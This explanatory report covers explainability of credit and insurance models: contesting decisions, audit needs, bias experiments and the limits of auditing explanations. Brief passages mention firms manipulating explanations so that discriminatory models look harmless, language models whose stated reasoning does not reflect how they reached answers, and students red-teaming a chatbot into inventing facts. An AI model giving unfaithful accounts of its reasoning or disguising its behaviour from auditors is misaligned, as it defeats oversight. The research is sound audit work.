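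The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce handwritten notes and early drafts, and a loan applicant could produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, since nobody can know in advance whether a loan will be repaid. But the bank has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to explain why it should change the decision, and the two sides negotiate.

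Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often on average, if the estimates are perfect. When wrong decisions are simply counted, this holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would repay, and the bank lends to anyone with more than a 75% chance of repayment. If the bank can't tell the applicants apart, it gives each an 80% chance, lends to all of them and is wrong about 20. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 70% chance. The bank now lends only to the first 50, of whom 5 don't repay, and refuses 35 people who would have repaid, so it makes 40 wrong decisions instead of 20.

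The extra evidence still benefits the bank, whose profit rises from €20,000 to €30,000 if it earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €3,000 on each default. More evidence reduces the bank's total cost of mistakes but may leave applicants as a group worse off. This doesn't weaken the case of an individual who brings a new employment contract, but it is a reason to let applicants decide whether to submit more evidence rather than let banks collect it from everyone.

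Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence. Under the law's preamble, companies should also correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which could support access to one's data and to information about models that give conflicting predictions. No court ruling described here has extended these rights to predictive multiplicity. Lenders could also object to the cost of training many models and answering every submission. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender that can't give people what they need to contest a decision perhaps shouldn't automate it.

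### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote start with common types of mistake and ask whether a counterfactual would help someone detect each one.

A counterfactual explanation helps most when the complaint is discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may by itself be enough grounds to demand a review. A person can have a good case against a model that uses race even if its prediction is accurate. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues' finding that counterfactuals are weak evidence of a wrong prediction, because they deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

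In other cases, a counterfactual is not enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen people for low-skilled service jobs. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but he also needed to show that his illness explained the result and that the illness didn't affect his work. His earlier job reports supported this, but another applicant with the same result and the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

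Recourse methods mostly omit the counterfactuals that reveal discrimination, and the closest change is not necessarily the relevant one. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a man named Kenji would have been hired if he had had another year of experience or if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if a distance measure ranks the one about experience as closer.

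Testing for every form of discrimination requires changing features together as well as one at a time. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if she were white or a man, but accepted if she were both, so testing race and sex separately would miss the problem. With three such features there are 7 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. A company that picks which counterfactuals to disclose could easily leave out one that shows discrimination.

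Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model fails for an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have classified him this way if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But it doesn't apply to Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual points to the weak step in the prediction, but he can recognise it only if he knows a good deal about nutrition and blood disorders. If he did, he could cite his thalassemia as what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

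A counterfactual explanation reveals a mistake in the data only if it happens to mention the feature that contains it. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high relative to her income. She would discover the error if the bank told her what ratio it required, since she could calculate that hers is already lower, but not if it told her about some other feature. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm their data, which would catch the error whatever explanation she got.

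### Letting people question the model

Since nobody can know in advance which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose that affected people ask for their own. Someone who suspected discrimination could change their race in the file, see the model's output, and then try another change. This would make it harder for a company to choose the explanation most convenient for itself, and would let people use facts about themselves that the company doesn't know.

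The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal private information about other people or let someone reconstruct the model. Reconstructing a simple model takes very few questions. The invented bank's applicant already knows her score of 5. If the bank told her the new score each time, she could work out the entire formula from three questions that each changed one feature. If the bank answered only "approved" or "refused", it would give away less, but she would also learn less from each answer.

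A limit makes it important to ask the right questions, and most people don't know which those are. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache who can't tell which of their habits might have caused it until a doctor asks. They suggest that case workers who know the law, the statistics and the model could guide people in the same way. Companies could also publish a short summary of the features that matter most on average.

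Case workers cost money, and the information could help people game the model. Huang and Grote note that people who are already well off tend to be best at gaming it. They don't claim that their scheme is the only workable one, and it hasn't been tested on refused applicants. The scheme also seems unnecessary for the simplest errors. The applicant who has repaid her loan wouldn't need questions or a case worker if the refusal letter listed the data on her file.

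### Justifying the decision or explaining the model

Górski thinks the whole approach wrongly starts from methods meant for developers. A consumer who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal has little idea what to do with the figure. Górski calls such technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because the lender formally complies with the law but the consumer gains nothing.

Górski's alternative is a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and argues from them to the decision. The analogy is with a judge, whose brain corresponds to the model. We expect a judge to give written reasons that the losing side can answer, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A judge also can't simply write that an expert witness decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a decision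 just by citing a credit bureau's score.

Courts have not consistently required an explanation of the individual decision. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weights of the factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. These weights can mislead in an individual case. Income might count for half of the score in general, while one applicant is refused mainly because of their credit history.

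Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) take the opposite approach in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, looking for the technical methods that best fit the law. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness (how accurately a method reflects the model) and robustness (how stable its results are), then decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. A method's score for Article 86 is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, on a scale up to 1. The table shows five of the methods, including RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to help summarise a model as if-then rules. The rows for DiCE and LIME are calculated from the published ratings and formula.

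| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These scores are expert opinions expressed as numbers. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues changed all of them after reviewing the literature. The methods kept the same order when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings in that test. They state that a high score does not prove compliance.

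The ranking also has no category for whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, although Sovrano and colleagues describe this as one of the purposes of Article 86. SHAP ranks first and gets full marks for not leaving out features that matter, but it would put a 0 beside the loan that the invented bank's applicant had already repaid. DiCE scores lower, partly because its results change from one run to the next, but one of the several options it gives the applicant might well be to have no open loan.

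Górski's proposal has the opposite weakness, since a justification could be well argued and still give the wrong reason if it isn't reliably linked to what the model did. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented claims. A justification that gave the wrong reason would not meet the EU court's standard, which requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied.

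The two approaches can be used together. Sovrano and colleagues rate methods for extracting information from a model and treat presenting that information as a separate step, while Górski is mainly concerned with what the consumer reads. A bank could use a technical method to establish that the recorded loan lowered the applicant's score by three points, and then write that it refused her because its records showed an open loan. She could answer with proof that she had repaid it.

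## What auditors and supervisors need from an explanation

An auditor who checks the invented bank's model has to judge the model as a whole. The auditor must decide whether it is sound, meaning that its scores separate people who repay from people who don't, whether it is lawful, for instance in how it treats men and women, and whether the bank uses it as its documents describe. An explanation satisfies an auditor if it helps answer such questions with evidence that somebody else can check.

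The reasons for one refusal are weak evidence of how the bank decides in general. If the bank states that nationality plays no part in its decisions, even a thousand explanations that never mention nationality don't prove it. The auditor therefore needs global evidence, about the model as a whole. That evidence should also be reproducible, so that a colleague who repeats the test gets the same answer. LIME can fail to meet this requirement, because a second run with new altered copies of the file may give different weights.

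### Rules for managing model risk

Supervisors mostly deal with explanations through model risk management, the procedures that banks and insurers follow to avoid harm from faulty or misused models. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple of them mention explainability by name, but several common duties are hard to carry out without understanding the model:

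- Directors and senior managers have to know enough about a model to challenge it.
- Developers have to document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators who didn't build the model have to judge whether its design makes sense.
- Under the US guidance, staff who use the model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs look wrong.

Internal auditors usually check only that the bank has followed this process, although some rules also call for an independent review of the model itself.

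The invented bank could document its formula on one page, but a supervisor given every weight in a large neural network could still be unable to follow a decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Yet complexity adds to a model's risk rating, and the guidance is strictest for the riskiest models, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest requirements for explanation.

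Models bought from outside suppliers add to the difficulty. In a 2024 British survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because third parties had supplied it. The United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, but US guidance lets banks rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. The American and Japanese approaches let a validator approve a model mainly on evidence of how it behaves, without a full explanation of how it works.

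Explanation methods only partly fill the gap. An explanation may be unfaithful or misleading, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that it may also change drastically after a small change in the data or fail to hold for a wider population. There is also no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, which is especially awkward for auditors because they normally check claims against a standard.

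Insurance supervisors expect auditors to receive fuller technical information than policyholders. Their guidance allows insurers to explain a complex model with SHAP or LIME, but suggests a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. An insurer could also make its decisions with the simple model and use the complex one only to challenge and fine-tune the simple one. In one of the guidance's examples, a customer learns that her driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on her premium, her type of vehicle for 30% and her location for 20%. An auditor would still need to find out whether location stands in for ethnicity, because the percentages can't show that.

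### Whether good performance can replace an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes accept a model that falls slightly short of their standards for explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones. Developers would have to justify the extra complexity by comparing the models under very different conditions. The bank would also need safeguards, such as automatic shutoffs for extreme situations and frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent.

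They suggest tighter limits for models that calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain kinds of lending, or set a floor under the capital requirement so that a model's mistake couldn't push it too low. These measures reduce the damage if nobody has understood the model correctly, though they don't explain the model.

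The argument for this approach is that a ban would deprive banks of tools that might manage risk better. Dutch supervisors have pointed out that rules for capital models require "plausible and intuitive" results, while AI sometimes produces counterintuitive estimates that turn out to be more accurate. A strict demand for intuitive explanations could therefore exclude the better model. But Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have noted that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. When they don't, a bank that chooses the complex model loses clarity without gaining accuracy.

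Performance tests suit some audit questions better than others. They can show that a model has predicted defaults well so far, which is much of what an auditor needs to know about its soundness. They are less informative about how the model would perform in a recession unlike any in the data, where it would help to know what the model relies on. They can't settle whether the model is lawful, since a model can predict accurately and still discriminate.

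Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, looks more closely at explainability when a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It examines what drives the model's results and how the model behaves under different conditions to judge whether the results are plausible and robust.

### What people in finance report

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who worked with AI at banks, suppliers, consultancies and similar firms. Participants ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance. They generally thought a system had to be accurate and compliant before the other considerations mattered. Some who ranked compliance low did so because they took it for granted. One participant, who certifies AI systems, said that a system in financial services would not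 be approved without explainability. Another said that explanations were mostly for the regulator.

Two project managers at one bank reported that European authorities don't allow black-box models in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, write that some authorities accept that banks may use AI even to calculate capital. They cite the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo as having used machine learning for this. Both accounts could be true, because not all machine learning is opaque. But some staff may also believe that a practice is forbidden when supervisors only make it difficult.

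A participant at an AI supplier said that regulators in a less mature market weren't yet asking how models work. Another described a credit model in Asia that used signals such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The model helped the bank expand its credit card business by 40%, but the data scientists struggled to explain it to their colleagues, who were used to simpler formulas with fixed weights and couldn't follow SHAP charts. The participant had to sort the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect.

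The participant who certifies systems described an audit trail that becomes more technical at earlier steps. A customer at the end of the process might learn only that their account balance was too low. An auditor would trace that answer back through the earlier steps, where the explanation has to describe the underlying mechanics. A firm can then serve both from one record, provided the simple answer comes from the technical one. Some firms now use language models to put SHAP values into plain words, but another participant warned that the result may have little to do with the original input. People then have to check it by hand, which gives the auditor one more step to verify.

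The interviews are better evidence of what firms think supervisors want than of what supervisors want. Two participants had internal regulatory roles, but none is listed as working for a supervisory authority. Most participants worked for European institutions, where the rules are comparatively strict.

### Bias that explanations expose and bias they miss

Very few experiments have tested explanations on professional auditors. In the studies that come closest to audit work, online workers, students or a language model took the auditor's place. Several of these studies asked participants to decide individual cases, whereas an auditor judges the system that makes the decisions.

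In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a biased lending model. They added an invented gender for each borrower to real records of small loans, so that women in the data were less likely to repay on time. A model trained on these records favoured men. One version used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

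The 350 American participants saw the model's prediction for ten applicants and then made their own. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted. Goyal and colleagues compared how participants treated women and men with this ratio:

parity = share of women accepted ÷ share of men accepted

The model accepted 40% of the women and 60% of the men, which gives a parity ratio of 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The table shows what changed when participants saw explanations.

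| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Share of women accepted | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Parity of participants' decisions | −0.13 | −0.10 |

In a study by Goyal and colleagues, explanations exposed a model's bias against women when the chart listed gender but not when it listed a university. In both cases, people who saw explanations followed the biased model more closely and accepted fewer women. Some seem to have accepted the model's rating of the colleges as fact, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Explanations also made people's predictions slightly more accurate, but this is a poor defence of them because the researchers had built the gap between men and women into their estimates of who would repay, so copying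 the model's bias tended to count as correct.

Participants then learned that the model had failed the 0.8 test, and some also learned which universities mainly women attended. Among people who had received explanations of the university model, learning both facts raised parity by 0.16 and made the model seem less fair. But parity was still no better than among people who had received neither explanations nor these facts, so the extra information seems mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

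The two facts that helped are the kind of global evidence an auditor would collect. An auditor can calculate parity from a list of decisions, and can check how university relates to gender, without seeing any explanations. But lenders may not have the data. US law doesn't allow them to consider gender in lending, and the original loan records didn't include it, so Goyal and colleagues had to invent it.

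Explanations can also change the pattern of people's mistakes without reducing their number. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same 14 AI recommendations. Eight were correct, and the other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The two sets of highlights came from different models that agreed on all 14 biographies.

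| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who saw gendered words overruled the AI more often than those who saw job-related words, but they overruled its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Because their changes often went against the stereotype, their mistakes fell more evenly on men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Gendered words cut that gap to about 10 points, and job-related words widened it.

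An auditor who judged the models by the highlighted words would have passed one and failed the other, although both made the same stereotyped mistakes about the same people. The words show what each model relied on, which may matter legally, but the auditor has to count the errors to learn whether more of them affect women.

### How many questions an auditor has to ask

Explanations can also make an audit quicker. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many files an auditor must submit to learn whether a secret model uses a particular feature. The company answers each file with a decision and an explanation of an agreed type. The auditor knows what type of model it is, but not its weights. They measure the use of a feature as follows:

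s = share of pairs that get different decisions, among all pairs of files that differ only in that feature

If s is 0, the auditor must always conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. If s is above a chosen level ε, the auditor must detect this with probability at least 1 − δ.

The simplest method needs no explanations and works for any model. The auditor submits random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, until one pair gets two different decisions. If the share of pairs that get different decisions, s, is above ε, the probability that n pairs all fail to reveal the feature's effect is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The auditor therefore needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in more than 1% of pairs.

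For a linear model, such as the invented bank's, a single counterfactual is enough:

1. The files that score exactly at the threshold form a flat surface.
2. The shortest straight line from any other file to that surface meets it at a right angle.
3. Moving along this line changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature with a weight of 0 doesn't change at all.
4. The auditor submits one file, compares it with its closest counterfactual and checks whether the feature has changed.

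The invented bank's applicant needs three more points. The weights are 2, −3 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so each feature changes by its weight × 3 ÷ 14. In the counterfactual, the applicant has about €4,300 more income, 0.64 fewer loans and 0.21 more years in the job. An auditor can tell from these changes that the bank uses all three features, and in what proportions.

This counterfactual is useless to the applicant. One in which she had three more years in the job would suit her better, but the auditor would learn about only one feature from it. The two audiences therefore need different distance measures.

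Anchors, which describe a region of files that all get the same decision, are less dependable. Suppose a model refuses everyone below an income the auditor doesn't know, and the auditor learns that it refused an applicant with €30,000. An anchor stating that it refuses everyone between €20,000 and €30,000 adds nothing the auditor couldn't already infer. An anchor that runs from €30,000 to €34,900 would rule out most of the possible thresholds. Yadav and colleagues prove that with the least helpful true anchors, the auditor of a linear model is no better off than with the decisions alone. In both cases, the number of questions the auditor must ask grows with the number of features.

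Typical anchors did much better in experiments. On a set of income records, the auditor needed fewer than half as many questions to estimate the model's weights equally well. The experiments also covered decision trees, where the explanation is the chain of conditions that led to the decision. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed 54 questions on average to find that it used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

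These savings depend on the company giving truthful explanations, and whether it does is a separate problem. The single-counterfactual result also applies only to linear models, so it doesn't cover neural networks. And the auditor has to know which feature to ask about. If an auditor had asked whether Goyal and colleagues' university model used gender, the correct answer would have been no.

The invented bank might reveal this much of its formula to a supervisor with a duty of confidentiality, but it would probably object to telling a journalist the same.

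### Evidence for audits of language models

A language model has no short list of features to test, and it can answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. It can write out its reasoning, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that this account doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Some researchers therefore look for evidence in the model's internal activity.

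Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether evidence from inside a language model improves an audit report. The auditor, a small language model, wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. It always had the passage, but the accompanying evidence varied. Surface evidence consisted of notes and key sentences from the passage. Internal evidence came from another language model's processing of the passage, and included labels for patterns of activity and words that the model's intermediate calculations favoured. As a check, Yoo sometimes gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it.

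Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied | Correct | Grounded in the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports had about ten citations each instead of four, which made them look better supported, but reviewers found them less grounded in the passage. Reports with evidence from the wrong passage also had nearly ten citations. Of those 60 reports, 39 badly misused the evidence but were still largely correct, because the auditor could also read the passage itself. Someone who checked only the conclusions would have missed the misuse, and only three of the 39 reports included a warning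 that the evidence was weak.

Reports that used both surface and internal evidence were the most useful, though Yoo cautions that the combination also contained far more material than surface evidence alone. The perfect misuse score for surface evidence is unsurprising, since those reports had no internal evidence to misuse. The experiment was about reading policy texts, so it doesn't show how well internal evidence would help somebody audit a lending model. AuditBench, another 2026 project, tests internal tools more directly, on language models with hidden behaviours.

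The check with swapped evidence would be easy to adapt to lending. A bank could give its validators the explanation for a different applicant and see whether their conclusions change. If the conclusions stay the same, the explanation contributed little to them.

People may also rely too heavily on AI when it helps them with an audit. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students on one university course to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by inventing facts about a product. The study calls the students auditors, but most had never tested an AI system in this way. They spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports.

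With the agents' help, students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks, but 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without it. Students often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change, so they used less independent judgment. The agents' suggestions also steered some students towards similar attacks.

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. In addition to a summary of failures, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding had come about, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix to see if it still worked. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. The tool's overview for practitioners lists unsuccessful attempts next to successful ones, so a reader can see that the 51 successes with the agents' help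 came from 310 attempts.

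## Whether an explanation can be checked against the model

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work, but only if they are true, and the bank under audit usually produces them. An auditor who doesn't trust the bank needs explanations that someone other than the bank can check against the model.

### The supplier's choices

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation possible, as does a company helping doctors use its diagnostic software. A bank that has refused an applicant knows that she may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it benefits from giving her one that she can't challenge. Human experts have a reason to be honest because people gradually stop trusting experts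 who mislead them, but an applicant may deal with the bank only once, which gives the bank less reason to protect her trust.

The bank can protect itself without giving a false explanation. It chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and often the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets to show how much these choices matter:

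- **Method:** For one person's predicted income, SHAP gave a lot of weight to one feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to another.
- **Counterfactual:** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, every person had more than 100 different counterfactuals to choose from.
- **Model:** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a person on whom they agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical person also worked for another model.
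- **Comparison group:** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

These examples are illustrative and may not represent what lenders do. The invented bank can also choose its comparison group, and SHAP gives the applicant's open loan a 0 or a −3 depending on that choice. If the bank knows its loan records are unreliable, it benefits from choosing the group that gives a 0, because only the −3 would prompt the applicant to check whether the loan on her file is really still open.

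Some suppliers may go further and tamper with the explanations. Bordt and colleagues cite repeated demonstrations that explanation methods can be manipulated, and a firm can make SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless. An outsider who sees only the explanations can't distinguish lenders that do this from the many that don't want to mislead anyone.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

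A consumer group could collect refusal and approval letters from many customers and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters this would take. Their auditor receives the files of randomly chosen people, along with the decision and explanation each person got, but can't submit invented files or look inside the model. Yadav and colleagues' auditor needed far fewer cases, but could choose which files to submit and assumed the answers were truthful.

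A local explanation applies to a region of similar files. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refuses people who have at least one open loan and earn no more than €30,000. The auditor can check what the bank decided for other applicants who meet both conditions. If there are 40 and the bank approved two, the explanation is wrong about 5% of them. A local explanation is an approximation, so one exception doesn't discredit it, and the auditor needs several files from the region to estimate how often it is wrong. If no other file falls inside the region, the auditor has nothing to compare the explanation with and can't tell whether the bank made it up.

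Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the quantities like this:

error of one explanation = share of people in its region whose decision it gets wrong

overall failure rate = share of explanations whose error is at least γ

λ = share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation covers

The auditor chooses γ, the error (such as 10%) at which an explanation becomes unacceptable. If the auditor collects n files and λ is the share expected to fall inside the smallest region, that region will contain about n × λ files. The auditor therefore needs many more files when regions are small.

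| Share of applicants in the region | Files expected in it, out of 10,000 | Files to collect to expect 40 in it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 40 billion |

An auditor might hope to get around this by combining a little evidence from each of many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a limit to how much this can help. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimated failure rate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong if:

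n ≤ 1 ÷ (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

Here ε is the margin of error the auditor allows. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of files needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. If ε is 0.01 and the smallest region holds one person in a billion, about 73,500 files are too few.

That figure is a minimum, and the number that guarantees success could be much larger. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a method that works for any model, and the number of files it needs is roughly:

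1 ÷ ε² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε²)

With γ at 10% and the other values unchanged, this comes to about a million billion files, more than the number of people who have ever lived. The formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing terms. The two results differ widely, but both grow as the regions shrink.

How small the regions are in practice is less certain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a population whose members lie on three spheres, one inside another, with a model that gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. They prove that an explanation based on a weighted sum, for someone on the outer sphere, must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than this share of the population:

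3^(1 − d)

In the paper's example, an explanation can cover at most one person in nine when there are three features, and at most about one in 1.2 billion when there are 20. The example is deliberately difficult, so it doesn't show that a real lender's explanations cover so few people. For images, the paper infers that the regions explanations cover are tiny because each explanation is so specific to one picture, but it doesn't measure them. The paper accepts that an auditor can check the rules that Anchors produces when the data have few features.

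A consumer group might therefore be able to check a lender that uses ten features, but not one that uses hundreds. A regulator could make checking easier by requiring lenders to state the region each explanation covers, as in Günther and colleagues' explanation card, and to make each explanation cover a minimum share of applicants. But an explanation that covers more people will usually be less accurate about each of them.

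This check doesn't work for SHAP, because it isn't clear which other people a SHAP value applies to. We can't infer anything definite about the next applicant from this applicant's SHAP value of 0 for her open loan. An explanation can also pass the check and still mislead. If a bank that refuses people born abroad gave their district as the reason, its letters could still contain few contradictions.

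### What wider access to the model changes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the way forward is to give auditors more access to the model, but they leave the question of what kind to later work. Letting an auditor submit invented files would already help a lot, because the auditor could create as many as necessary inside even the smallest region. By the same calculation as in Yadav and colleagues' random test, 299 random files from the region would give a 95% chance of exposing an explanation that is wrong about more than 1% of it, however small the region is.

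The auditor would still have to make the invented files resemble real applicants, since an explanation's error depends on the people it covers. The auditor would also have to confirm that the model being tested is the one the bank uses for its decisions.

Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner with this much access no longer needs the bank's explanations. The examiner can test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions about men and women on data that the bank didn't select. They advise examiners to ignore the explanations, because a bank has no incentive to provide ones that expose discrimination.

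This is good advice for an examiner who suspects the bank of hiding something, but it goes too far as a general rule. Truthful explanations let Yadav and colleagues' auditor ask far fewer questions. Applicants will also still receive explanations, so somebody has to check them even if the auditor learns nothing new about the model.

An auditor with the source code and training data can also check that the bank ran its explanation method correctly and with sensible settings, which would rule out tampering. But if several methods and settings are sensible, the auditor has no grounds for calling the bank's choice wrong. An auditor with wider access can therefore confirm that an explanation is true, but not that the applicant should have received that explanation rather than another.

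A regulator could narrow the choice of explanations by prescribing the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. US credit rules instead let the lender decide how to select its reasons for a refusal, as long as they accurately describe the factors it scored. Even under strict rules, a lender could still choose among equally accurate models that produce different explanations.

Bordt and colleagues concluded that if society is unwilling to give suppliers any such discretion, it has to require interpretable models. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them with an uncooperative supplier. A lender could still choose among several interpretable models, but anyone allowed to see the chosen one could check its explanations by hand.

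Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect suppliers to strongly resist publishing models that are valuable intellectual property. Giving access only to a supervisor bound by confidentiality could avoid most of this conflict, but the public would then have to trust the supervisor's word.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree

An auditor with access to the model also needs a way to score how faithful an explanation is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures, all of which change parts of the input and observe how the model's score responds. Three of them show how the measures differ:

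infidelity = average of (score change that the attributions predict − actual score change)²

sufficiency = score for the full file − score with only the named features kept

comprehensiveness = score for the full file − score with the named features removed

The score in these formulas is the model's support for the decision it made. Low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness count as signs of a faithful explanation. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low figure means that the named features nearly suffice to produce the decision.

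At the invented bank, the applicant scored four points less than the average applicant, so we can treat those four points as the support for refusing her. Removing a feature then means replacing it with the average applicant's value. SHAP attributes two points each to her income and her years in the job, and none to the loan. Replacing each feature in turn changes the score by exactly these amounts, so infidelity is 0. Keeping only income and years in the job preserves all four points, so sufficiency is also 0. Removing both eliminates all four points, so comprehensiveness is 4. These are the best possible values for all three measures.

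The measures can disagree when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented four-feature model that scores the full file at 20. They compare three attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they treat the two highest-weighted features as the named ones.

| Attribution | Weights of the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
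|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. A's weights match the effect of removing each feature individually, but its two named features produce a score of only 1 by themselves. B's named features preserve more of the score than those of A or C. Removing C's named features lowers the score the most. A supplier allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results could present any of the three as the most faithful.

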